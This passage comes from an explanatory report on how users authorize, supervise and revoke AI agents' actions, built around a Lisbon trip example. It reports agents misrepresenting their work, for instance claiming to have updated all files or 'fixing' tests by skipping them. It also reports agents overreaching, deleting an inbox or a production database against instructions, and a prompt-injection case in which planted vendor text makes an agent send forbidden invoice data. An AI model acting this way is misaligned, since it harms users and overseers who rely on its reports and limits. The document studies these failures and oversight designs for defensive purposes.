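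Penalties and concern for reputation also work less well on AI agents than on human ones. Kolt argues that fines, prison and disgrace do not deter software that does not value money, freedom or reputation. Programming an agent to value its own money might make fines work, but would also create a conflict of interest between the agent and its user. The company that provides the agent does care about its reputation, which gives it a reason to build careful agents, but with millions of users it has less reason to worry about one ruined trip than a travel agent with forty clients does.

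AI agents have some advantages over human ones. Kolt notes that they often fail through lack of competence, not disloyalty, so the missing incentives may matter less than they would for a person. Developers can also make agents record everything they do, and can run experiments on them that nobody could run on a human assistant. But a complete record helps only if somebody has the time and skill to check it.

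Finally, it is reasonable to trust a lawyer partly because a client harmed by the lawyer's carelessness knows whom to complain to and can seek compensation. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) finds that an agent system can offer controls during use and a complaint channel afterwards without connecting either to the action that caused the harm. Also, the person who needs a remedy is often not the one who gave permission.

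### Withdrawing permission from a chain of agents

A lawyer generally cannot pass a client's work to someone else without the client's consent, except in an emergency. AI agents can routinely bring in other agents, which makes permission harder to withdraw. Suppose the Lisbon user's agent has asked a hotel company's agent to hold a room, and she then cancels the trip. Her own agent stops, but Jenkins and colleagues warn that another agent in the chain may continue as if she still consented, and that other companies may already have stored her data.

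*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) explains why a "stop" message is not enough. The system must refuse new work, and it must also finish, block or attach to a new permission any work it accepted under the old one. Cancelling everything further down the chain of agents would also cancel work that some of them are doing for other people, and it could still miss a message or reservation that has already left the chain.

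According to *VERA* (2026), a more precise system would have to identify which delegation the user has withdrawn. Agents with another valid source of authority would keep working, while any agent that had lost all its authority would stop, even at a different company. For instance, if the Lisbon user and a colleague had both asked for the hotel room, her withdrawal should not cancel his request.

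None of this can retrieve what an agent has already sent. A client who fires a lawyer can't take back the lawyer's letters either, so it would be unfair to require that everything an agent does be reversible. Medical researchers have faced the same problem for many years without solving it. *Ethical aspects of human biobanks*, a review of the ethics of storing tissue samples, found no consensus on what participants can withdraw or at which point in a study. But a chain of agents can do far more than a lawyer before the user changes her mind.

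*Delegation Rights* (2026) argues that if people cannot effectively revoke a delegation, delegating would start to resemble handing over the account itself. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the AI AGENT Act would have NIST, the US standards institute, identify or develop technical standards for delegating and revoking consent.

### What users complain about

The optimistic case depends on users noticing when something goes wrong. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, studied what they do notice. They collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026, and looked for cases in which an agent handled a task in a way its user did not expect. They built an initial set of categories from 120 posts, used a language model to search for missing ones, and then used it to label the whole collection. When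 they checked a sample by hand, the labels were nearly always right (95% precision), but the model missed about a third of the failures. It found 6,623 in total, which the researchers sorted into 23 categories and seven groups:

- **Termination and resource failures (29.0%):** the agent runs on without progress, uses too many resources or stops too early.
- **Adherence failures (26.8%):** it ignores an instruction, for example, or departs from an agreed plan.
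- **Misrepresentation (17.3%):** it gives a false account of its actions, tools, sources or surroundings.
- **Autonomy boundary failures (15.7%):** it oversteps its authority, or asks when it should have gone ahead.
- **Social norm violations (6.8%):** it flatters the user, for example, or sounds more certain than it should.
- **Exposure of information (2.5%):** it discloses data to people or tools that should not have them.
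- **Deceptive optimization (1.9%):** it appears to succeed without achieving what the user wanted, as when an agent "fixes" failing software tests by skipping them.

The boundary failures include overreach, where the agent goes beyond the user's task (7.5% of all failures), and consequential actions taken without asking (4.2%). Complaints about agents that asked too often were rarer (1.2%). These are shares of complaints, mostly from programmers, and do not show how often agents fail. Adherence failures fell from 31% to 21% of all failures over the period, which may mean agents have become better at following instructions.

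Mittal and colleagues also showed short descriptions of failures to 73 experienced users. The more severe users considered a type of failure, the harder they expected it to be to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61 between severity and noticeability across the 23 categories). Users who judge an agent only by its results may therefore miss serious failures. One Reddit user found that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged after reporting that it had updated them all.

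People may also object when the result is good. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, asked 20 computer science students to complete five tasks with OpenClaw, an agent that can edit files, run commands and send email. After each task, the students rated the agent from 1 to 5:

| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted it to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition payment deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
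| Draft and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check that an assignment is ready to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

Most students thought the email was adequate or good, but all 20 objected that the agent had sent it without asking. The researchers call this delegation regret, meaning that the user accepts that the agent did the job competently but regrets that it acted without explicit authorization. The email received the lowest success rating of the five tasks, though, so its quality may explain part of the reaction.

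It is less clear that the agent exceeded its authority, because the task was to draft *and send* the email. One student admitted having told it to send the message, but still thought "there should exist a guardrail to prevent it from taking final actions". This sounds more like "you should have asked me first" than "you had no authority to do that". The students may also have meant to permit sending only an email they had seen. If so, their words authorized more than they intended, and the agent had permission under accounts of consent based on evidence but not under those based on intentions.

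The study was small, every student did the tasks in the same order, and this version of OpenClaw did not offer previews. The contrast with the assignment task is still informative. The researchers considered that task the most serious of the five, yet few students wanted the agent to ask first, probably because the agent only identified the right file and left them to submit it.

On this evidence, the Lisbon user would want to see the note to her host before it went out, and perhaps the ticket before the agent paid for it. Either preview would come too late to stop the agent from searching her old mail. Several students had a similar concern about the simplest task, in which the agent opened financial documents unrelated to the deadline they had asked about.

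## What happens when users must approve each action?

The students who objected to the unseen email were asking for a permission prompt. With such a prompt, the software that runs the agent pauses before a sensitive step, such as sending a message, shows the user what is about to happen, and asks her to allow or deny that action. If she denies it, the agent receives the refusal and usually looks for another way to do the task. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found this kind of approval in 15 of the 21 agent products they examined.

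A permission prompt seems to meet the usual conditions for consent better than anything else a provider could offer. The agent has already chosen the action, so the user does not have to predict it. The scope is narrow, perhaps one message to one person, and she can refuse before anything happens. Wang and colleagues add that she states what she wants directly, so no second AI model has to infer it from a vague instruction. If the Lisbon user had seen the text of the note to her host before the agent sent it, it would be clear whether she meant to accept a dinner invitation.

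Products differ in how often they ask for approval. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action that had a permission setting, and the researchers found no way to approve any in advance. Its agent mode, which works in a remote browser, had no permission settings and opened Gmail without asking. The Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even though they had selected "Needs approval". Users who expect to be asked about every action may assume that the agent has done nothing if it hasn't asked.

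### One dangerous command

Permission prompts can only protect people who pay attention to them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the largest test of whether people do. Anthropic, which makes the programming agent Claude Code, hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

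Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) stopped the command and the rest approved it. The share who stopped it was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Fatigue may explain some of the fall, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late results come from different people. If the testers who clicked fastest also got through the most prompts, they would make up more of the later group, and part of the fall would reflect differences between the testers. Fatigue also cannot explain why about 83% of testers approved the command early on.

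The testers were not working on their own projects and had no files of their own to lose, so they may have had little reason to protect the test environment. But people who know they are being evaluated may be more careful than usual. The rate for people doing their own work could therefore be higher or lower than 13.6%.

Anthropic also sells the alternative, an automated check. It published the study to explain why this check would replace most prompts by default, and it reports that the check blocked 89% of the same commands. The software developer Simon Willison wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about resisting attacks, but he accepts in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that "confirmation fatigue is real". Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, concedes that automated review is "arguably a regression" for someone who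 checks every action carefully.

People outside software also approve actions they did not ask for. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found that participants without software backgrounds who reviewed every action still approved 40.3% of the overreach.

### Users reject plans more often than actions

Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts for single actions, compared with 93% in the earlier post. But they reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them for approval.

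If 97% of the requests were fine, perfectly careful users would also approve 97% of them, so the 97% figure does not prove that users are careless. The tester study is more informative because people should have refused, and 86.4% approved anyway.

The contrast with plans suggests that people still exercise judgment when asked a question they can answer. A plan describes what the agent intends to do, so a user can compare it with what she wants. A single command may be hard to interpret, and she may already have been asked to approve dozens that afternoon.

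But plans may also deserve rejection more often. A plan is the agent's first guess at what the user wants, and some users probably reject one just to request a change. We therefore can't use the difference between 39% and 3% to measure how much more attention people pay to plans. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of how developers approve agents' actions, suggests that agents could confirm the goal and scope before starting a task as well as asking about individual actions. The difference does support that suggestion.

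### When several prompts carry a harmful step

A long task may involve more than one harmful step. Suppose that a user stops each one with probability *p*, and that her answers are independent, meaning that her answer to one prompt does not change the chance that she stops another. If *n* prompts each carry a harmful step, then:

- P(at least one passes) = 1 − *p*ⁿ
- P(all of them pass) = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

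Using the testers' overall rate, *p* = 0.136, gives:

| Prompts carrying a harmful step | At least one passes | All pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.4% | 86.4% |
| 2 | 98.2% | 74.6% |
| 3 | 99.7% | 64.5% |
| 5 | more than 99.9% | 48.1% |

The middle column applies when each step does damage by itself, such as deleting a folder. The last column applies when the harm requires every step, so that a single refusal would prevent it. Even a very careful user who stopped 95% of harmful steps would let at least one of ten through about 40% of the time.

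The independence assumption is probably wrong, because some people read most prompts and others read almost none. In the extreme case, 13.6% of users would stop every harmful step and the rest would stop none. Both columns would then stay at 86.4% however many prompts there were. So when harm requires five approvals, the chance that all five pass could be well above 48.1%. Asking the same inattentive person five times does not provide five separate checks. (A user who catches one harmful step might also become more suspicious of the next, which would help her.)

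### Fatigue or preference?

Anthropic calls it approval fatigue when people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention to what they are approving. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

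One interviewee worried about permissions at first, but the requests were so similar that they "stopped caring". Another said that having to click every ten seconds "kind of defeats the point of being faster". About three quarters of practitioners said they looked more closely at risky requests, such as those to write or delete something or gain higher privileges. These are self-reports, and people may overstate how careful they are.

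Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a deadline, and that developers should not treat it as a stable preference. If a user clicks "allow" twenty times because she is in a hurry, software that learns from her past answers could start granting permissions she never wanted to give.

Reflexive approval also matters morally, because it may not be an authorization in Faden and Beauchamp's sense. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a small study of 16 people, 13 said they used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss prompts, which meant giving broad permission in response to a narrow question.

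But some people approve without looking because they have good reason to trust the agent, and their clicks on "allow" look the same as those of people who are exhausted. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, which covers an Anthropic study of Claude Code use, reports that new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions and that experienced users give it more autonomy. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users also interrupt more often when something seems unusual. They may be supervising the agent differently, much as a manager stops signing off every letter from an assistant who has proved reliable.

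Denials can be ambiguous too. A user who refuses to let an agent read her passwords file might be objecting to that one action, or to any approach that needs her password. Salerno and colleagues recommend that products let users say which they mean.

### Does approving make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". The user has to get her own task done while supervising an agent whose actions arrive faster than she can review them. She also loses practice at the work as she does less of it herself. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described it as an irony of automation that the more a system can do, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails.

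The paper also warns of a feedback loop. Developers may treat user approvals as evidence that an agent did well and use them in training. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training could make agents' plans sound more confident and easier to skim, and users would then examine them even less. This is a prediction, and the paper calls the loop "potential". The evidence that automation erodes skill is stronger, but much of it comes from other kinds of work.

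One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorize, often as part of a plan already under way. This difference is a good reason to expect people to learn more slowly, but it does not show that they cannot learn.

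### Careful reading is not always enough

Some approval prompts leave out information the user needs to judge the action. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of AI agents misusing files, such as by deleting documents or leaking passwords. They judged that failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some cases involved both). For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but it does not show the code in the file, which determines what the command does. People are more likely to report disasters than ordinary sessions, so these numbers do not show how often approval fails.

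People can also actively check an agent's work and still miss problems. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw coding agents. They ran tests and inspected the results, but did not produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although they found defects much more often on some tasks than others.

### A harmless step that completes a forbidden task

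Even an accurate description of one action can leave out what makes it wrong. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor "summary totals only". Instructions planted in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient, the agent is allowed to send email, and the file name is unremarkable. The request doesn't mention that the file contains the raw rows, which the user had told the agent not to send.

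If she clicks "allow", she probably has not consented under Dougherty's Due Diligence Principle, because her original instruction is reliable evidence that she did not intend to permit sending this file. On the mental account, she intended to send a file of totals, and this is a different file. A specific approval given seconds before the act can therefore fail to authorize it.

Hossain and colleagues tested whether a better approval screen would help. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four designs. The first was a conventional prompt with a short description of the action. The second added technical details, such as the exact file and recipient. The third also showed the user's original instruction and a chronological log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third, but combined the relevant ones into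 a statement of the consequence, for instance that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. It did not say whether this broke the user's rule.

Each participant made 12 decisions, six about harmful requests and six about legitimate ones, for 960 in total:

| Screen | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision | Workload (0–100) |
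|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| Assembled consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Presenting the same information as a consequence seemed to help further, but the study was too small to be sure. After statistical adjustment, the fourth screen reduced harmful approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. When the violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, participants approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with each screen.

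The better screens also take more time and effort. At the median time per decision, 50 decisions would take about 28 minutes with the assembled consequence and 14 with the short description. People who spend twice as long on each prompt might start skimming sooner, but a session of 12 decisions is too short to show whether they do.

Half of the requests in the experiment were harmful, which gave participants reason to stay alert. In ordinary use, harmful requests are presumably much rarer. If only ten in a thousand were harmful and people responded at the same rates, showing them the assembled consequence instead of the short description would stop about three more harmful actions and block about 58 more legitimate ones. That might be worthwhile for bank transfers, but probably not for calendar entries. People might also stop reading the consequences if nearly all of them were harmless.

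### Asking less often

Zhong and colleagues propose letting the agent work first and asking the user to approve the results. Their file system keeps an agent's changes separate until the user reviews them, and it interrupts the task only to ask about sensitive access. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before with fewer interruptions. The user sees which files have changed, so she does not have to guess what a command will do. But this works only for actions the system can hold back or undo.

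Mitchell and colleagues recommend grouping related actions for review. They also suggest that organizations give reviewers breaks, rotate their duties, plant known errors to check their attention, and choose reviewers who do not benefit from approving. Most of these measures suit a company with staff. The Lisbon user has nobody to take over when she gets tired, and she benefits from approving because she wants the trip booked. Her agent could still group the actions by showing her the ticket, the insurance and the note to her host on one screen before it pays for or sends anything.

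## Can users set an agent's permissions in advance?

The Lisbon user could avoid many permission prompts by setting the agent's permissions before it starts. She could take her time and would need to decide only once. But she would have to decide before knowing which flight the agent will pick or what it will write to her host.

She could authorize the agent in several ways, which the table lists from loosest to strictest:

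| Form | For the Lisbon trip | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | She tells the agent, "Ask me before you pay for anything" | The agent's own reading of her words |
| Standing rules | She sets spending to "ask" and deleting to "never" | Software between the agent and its tools |
| Access for one task and period | She lets the agent read her calendar and use one booking site until Friday | The calendar service and the booking site |
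| Signed mandate | She signs a limit of 900 euros, payable only to certain airlines | The airline and the payment companies |

A standing permission is a rule that a user sets in advance to allow or forbid a class of actions, or to make the agent ask about each one. The stricter forms of authorization depend less on the agent's judgment. For example, an airline can refuse a payment above 900 euros even if the agent has misunderstood the request.

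### Instructions and enforced boundaries

In February 2026, a safety researcher at Meta told an OpenClaw agent to "confirm before acting". Yan recounts that the agent still began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox and did not stop when she told it to. *Options, Not Clicks* describes a similar case in which a coding agent deleted a company's production database and all its backups in one step, even though the agent's instructions prohibited destructive operations.

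The researcher clearly had not permitted the deletions under any account of consent. Her instruction limited what the agent was allowed to do, but the agent could still delete messages because she had given it access to her mailbox. The instruction was only one of many pieces of text that affected the model's next step, and a model can misinterpret such text or give it less weight as a session gets longer.

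An enforced boundary is a check outside the model. If the mail service had held every deletion until the researcher approved it, the agent could not have emptied her inbox on its own, even if it ignored her instruction.

Standing rules can provide such a check, but the software has to identify which rule applies. Yan built a program that sits between an agent and its tools, uses a language model to classify each tool by what it can do, and then applies the user's rules. In a simulation, "never" rules failed to block 14% of the tools they should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. Yan deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes tools, so the error rates might be lower in ordinary use. But a user who sets deleting to "never" would probably not expect any exceptions.

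### Access for one task

A service can enforce a user's limits only if it knows what they are. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose a way to tell it. Their system would let a service verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, which person the agent acts for, and what that person has permitted. It extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, existing standards that let people log in to one service with an account from another, or let a calendar app read an airline itinerary. It works as follows:

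1. The user proves her identity to an identity provider, such as the company that runs her email account.
2. She registers the agent with that provider. The agent's maker could do this automatically.
3. She signs a delegation token, a digital document that authorizes the agent to act for her. It refers to a token that identifies her and another that identifies the agent, and it can state the agent's goal, its limits and an expiry date.
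4. The agent presents the tokens to a service, which checks that they are genuine and still valid before it grants access.

South and colleagues distinguish between limiting an agent's tasks ("draft a financial report") and limiting its resources, such as the files and accounts it can use. They recommend relying mainly on resource limits because ordinary software can enforce them, for example by checking whether a folder is on a permitted list. Task limits are less clear-cut because people can disagree about what counts as drafting a report.

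Few users would want to write such lists themselves. In the proposed system, a user describes her limits in plain language, a language model converts them into formal rules, and she reviews the result. South and colleagues admit that she may miss subtle errors. For example, the model might turn "up to 900 euros" into a 900-euro limit on each payment instead of on the whole trip. Someone could also trick the model into writing rules broader than she intended.

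For the Lisbon trip, the token could record that this agent may read the user's calendar, search her mail from the past year and use one booking site until Friday. The mail service would then block the agent from reading her ten-year-old letters. A booking site that stores her card could also enforce the spending limit, which is safer than giving the agent the card number and asking it to stay within budget.

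The token is less useful for limiting what the agent does with its access. Permission to send mail to the host covers both a note that gives her arrival time and one that accepts a dinner invitation.

### A mandate that the airline can check

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, applies signed permission to purchases. Google released version 0.2 when it donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards. According to PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance*, the association announced in April 2026 that it would use AP2 and a Mastercard framework to develop specifications for purchases that agents initiate.

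AP2 uses mandates, which are signed digital records of what a user has authorized. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers how it may pay. If the user is present at the end, she signs for the exact purchase. If she wants the agent to buy without her, AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* sets out a longer procedure, which would work like this for the Lisbon trip:

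1. The agent turns her request into two "open" mandates, which contain limits instead of a particular flight and price.
2. A "trusted surface" shows her the limits. This is a screen that must run on ordinary software, with no language model involved. She confirms her identity, for example with a fingerprint, and approves.
3. The trusted surface signs the mandates and ties them to this agent, so that another agent cannot use them.
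4. The user leaves. The agent chooses a flight, and the airline signs a record of exactly what it is selling and at what price.
5. The agent writes "closed" mandates for that purchase, signs them with its own key and attaches the open mandates that she approved.
6. The company that holds her payment details checks the payment against her limits and releases a payment code for this purchase. The airline checks the items against her limits, and its payment processor checks that the payment matches the purchase.
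7. The airline and the processor issue signed receipts.

If one of these companies does not recognize a limit, it must treat the limit as unmet. It can then ask the user to approve the final purchase directly.

The mandates can limit the seller, the items, the payment method, the amount and the date, so the 900 euros and the deadline are easy to record. For repeated purchases, they can also limit the total and the frequency. The outcome for the insurance depends on whether the mandate includes a list of items. AP2 requires the purchase to match such a list exactly, so if the list contains only acceptable flights, the airline must reject an order that also includes insurance. If there is no list, the insurance is allowed as long as the total stays within the limit. The protocol can enforce either reading of "up to 900 euros", but only after someone has noticed the ambiguity.

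Other limits are harder to record because version 0.2 has no built-in type for "refundable" or "arrives before noon". Developers can define new types, but these help only if the airline's software can check them. The mandates also don't cover the agent's search through her mail or its note to the host, since neither is a purchase.

### What a signature proves

AP2's documentation calls the signed mandate proof of the user's intent. A valid signature is strong evidence that she approved certain limits, but she may have misunderstood them, for example by assuming that "up to 900 euros" covered only the ticket. A mandate could therefore satisfy the payment industry's rules without being what Faden and Beauchamp call an autonomous authorization.

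In one version of the system, the agent's provider gets the user's approval and then signs with its own key instead of hers. A merchant then has to trust that the provider asked her and showed her the limits clearly. The same company may run both the agent and the trusted surface, but it must prevent the agent from accessing the signing key.

The agent also drafts the limits. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* does not cover how the agent works out what the user wants, so an agent that has misunderstood her will give her the wrong limits to sign. She should be able to catch a wrong date or price, but she is less likely to notice a missing limit, such as a list of permitted items.

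A mandate is still much better evidence of consent than a click on a provider's terms. If she later disputes the purchase, the mandates and receipts show what she and each company saw.

The protocol also assumes that developers cannot prevent prompt injection (instructions planted in content the agent reads), so it treats every agent as a potential attacker. Its limits cap the damage, but a manipulated agent could still buy the Lisbon user a terrible flight for 899 euros.

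The industry has not settled on a common way to share this information. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that EMVCo, which sets technical standards for card payments, is developing a way for merchants and card companies to see what a consumer authorized an agent to do. Andrew Shikiar, chief executive of the FIDO Alliance, writes in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that how to confirm who is behind an agent's transaction remains unresolved.

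### Standing rules over a simulated day

Even a system that enforces limits perfectly can only protect people who set some. In August 2026, Yan tested whether people set limits, using 113 participants in the United States who did not work in software. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, which included sorting an inbox, getting to the airport and planning a trip. The day's tasks required 11 of these actions. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the person's private messages.

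Yan compared three ways of controlling the assistant. One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, a language model reviewed the actions, let some through and referred the rest, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant. The third group set standing rules before the day began, choosing "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

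| | Approve each action | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time on rules and decisions | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

People with standing rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than people who approved each action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than people with automated review (3.2 to 25.8). Only the first difference remained statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The rules reduced the number of prompts but did not reliably save time over a single day. All three groups allowed nearly all of the required actions.

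Participants left most decisions for later, choosing "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The 35 participants faced 245 cases of overreach. "Never" rules blocked 31 of these and "allow" rules let 15 through. The other 199 led to prompts, and participants approved 133 of them. So of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead, participants had approved about 90% when prompted.

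These participants were also more likely than the others to approve overreach. When the assistant asked to add $12 of travel insurance that nobody had requested, 61% of those who saw the prompt said yes, compared with 35% of people who were asked to approve every action. For requests to read private messages, the figures were 74% and 35%.

Some of this gap may come from who saw the prompts. People who had chosen "never" for private information did not see the request to read their messages, so those who did see it may have been more permissive. But that can't explain why standing rules did worse overall, because the 39.6% includes everything the "never" rules blocked. Approval fatigue doesn't obviously explain it either, since the people who saw the most prompts approved the smallest share of overreach. People who had set rules may have felt they had already dealt with the risk, but the study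 did not test this.

Yan first assigned participants to the three groups at random, but then recruited more people for the standing-rules group alone to bring it closer to the others in size. The later recruits might have differed from the earlier ones. Among the 94 people from the original randomized sample, however, those with standing rules blocked 25 points less overreach than those who approved each action (95% interval 9.8 to 40.2), a slightly larger difference than in the full sample. Only 16 of the 94 had standing rules, so the estimate is imprecise.

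The setting is a more serious limitation, because participants earned 10 dollars for about 11 minutes' work and could not lose any money or mail. The three designs also differed in several ways, so the study cannot show that writing rules made people less careful.

### Having a preference and committing to a rule

Yan attributes the result to the difference between having a preference and committing to a rule. Someone can prefer that an assistant not read her messages and still hesitate to forbid it in every future case. She can choose "ask" to express caution, but that setting blocks an action only if she later says no.

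Before the simulated day, participants answered two questions about each category, such as whether an assistant should read their private messages without being asked. In 22 cases, a participant answered both times that the assistant should act automatically, or both times that it should never act. Only half of these preferences led to the matching rule.

Participants' preferences also changed when the assistant asked for permission. They approved 24 of 56 requests for overreaching actions that they had earlier said the assistant should never take on its own. They may have changed their minds for good reasons, or found it easier to say yes to a specific request.

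Yan counted an action as overreach if the assigned task did not require it, but someone who reads "Add $12 travel insurance to your trip" and agrees has arguably authorized it. Some of the study's "failures" may therefore be cases of people accepting a useful suggestion. Even so, "ask" does not help a user who wants a rule to protect her from decisions she might make in a hurry.

Choosing "ask" was often reasonable. The assistant needed to spend 35 dollars on an airport ride that the participant had requested, so "never spend" would have blocked it, while "always spend" would have allowed the lounge pass. But none of the required actions involved private information. If everyone had chosen "never" for that category and decided everything else as before, the share of overreach blocked would have risen from 39.6% to about 54%. Participants did not know what the assistant would ask for, however,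 so they could not know that this rule would not block any required action.

### Narrower choices

People may be more willing to commit to a narrower rule. *Options, Not Clicks* tested ConLeash, a system that offers limited permissions when an agent asks to do something. Suppose an agent wants to search a company's files for prices. An ordinary prompt might offer "allow once" or "always allow", and "always allow" would cover searches of the whole computer. ConLeash could instead offer permission to search only the sales folder. If the agent later tries to search the user's home folder, ConLeash asks again.

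ConLeash describes each action by where the information comes from, where it goes, how sensitive it is, and what the action does to it. An action can run without a new prompt only if all four fall within a boundary the user has already approved. Permission to read files in the sales folder therefore does not cover deleting them or emailing them to a stranger. Users can also set absolute rules that a later "allow" cannot override, such as never sending files from outside a project to anyone outside the company.

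Sixteen people tried both ConLeash and ordinary prompts. They granted lasting permissions with limits 3.5 times more often under ConLeash than they granted unlimited ones with ordinary prompts, and 15 of them preferred ConLeash. (The other had no preference.)

This was a small study, and granting more permissions is not the same as preventing more harm. In a separate test on recorded agent sessions, the system detected 278 of the 291 actions that crossed a boundary, but that test does not show whether people chose sensible boundaries.

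The two studies are compatible. Yan's participants had to make rules for "spending money" in general before the assistant had done anything. ConLeash users could respond to an actual request and choose how broadly their answer would apply, so they did not have to imagine every future case, and a mistake would affect fewer cases. Yan similarly suggests that if a user repeatedly approves messages to one person, the system could offer to allow messages to that person while still asking about anyone new.

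### What the Lisbon user can settle in advance

Advance consent works best for limits that the user already understands and that software can check by comparing two values. The Lisbon user knows how much she can spend, which card she wants to use and when she needs to arrive. These limits mean the same thing whichever flight the agent finds, and companies can enforce them without knowing why she chose them.

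A user may need to combine several limits. In Yan's experiment, a cap of 40 dollars per purchase would have allowed the airport ride, but also the insurance and the lounge pass. A rule that allowed payments of up to 40 dollars only to the ride company would have let the ride through and blocked the other two.

Permissions should also expire. A year after granting access, a user may have forgotten that her agent can still read her mail, or she may have started using the account for something more sensitive. AP2 recommends that open mandates last no longer than the task requires and that shopping agents let users manage the active ones. Expiry is useful because it works even if the user forgets about the permission, whereas she has to remember to revoke it. Withdrawing permission from a chain of agents is also difficult.

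Even a clear limit can produce a bad result. If a direct flight costs 905 euros and the only flight under 900 involves a night in an airport, she would probably want to go five euros over her limit. A strict limit rules out the direct flight, but the agent can stop and ask her. Asking her only near a firm limit is more useful than an "ask" rule for all spending, because she will see fewer prompts and each will concern a choice she has reason to think about.

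She cannot settle in advance most of the agent's choices about how to carry out its task. Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, says that agents making payments "can decide if, when, and how to transact". Dozens of flights may satisfy her limits, and choosing among them means weighing price against sleep, or a short layover against the risk of missing a connection. She could turn some of these preferences into rules, such as "direct flights only", but writing rules for all of them would defeat the purpose of delegating.

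The note to her host involves both kinds of decision. She can name the host as the only permitted recipient and limit the agent to one message, and her mail service could enforce both limits. But the agent can't work out from a list of recipients whether she would enjoy the speakers' dinner.

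## Is the user bound by what the agent agrees to or does?

If the Lisbon user finds that she has paid for travel insurance she never requested, someone has to bear the cost. Under agency law, a human assistant's purchase would bind her if the assistant had actual or apparent authority, or if she ratified the purchase afterwards. Each of these three grounds gives a fairly clear answer for a human assistant, but the answers change for software, mostly to her disadvantage.

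### If a human assistant had booked the trip

Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent has actual authority if, when she acts, she reasonably believes from what the principal has said or done that the principal wants her to act that way. This authority extends to steps that the task requires. In an example from Open Casebook, a collection of law teaching materials, someone told to repair the brakes does not need separate permission to pick up a socket wrench, but the instruction hardly covers opening a laboratory to develop new braking technology.

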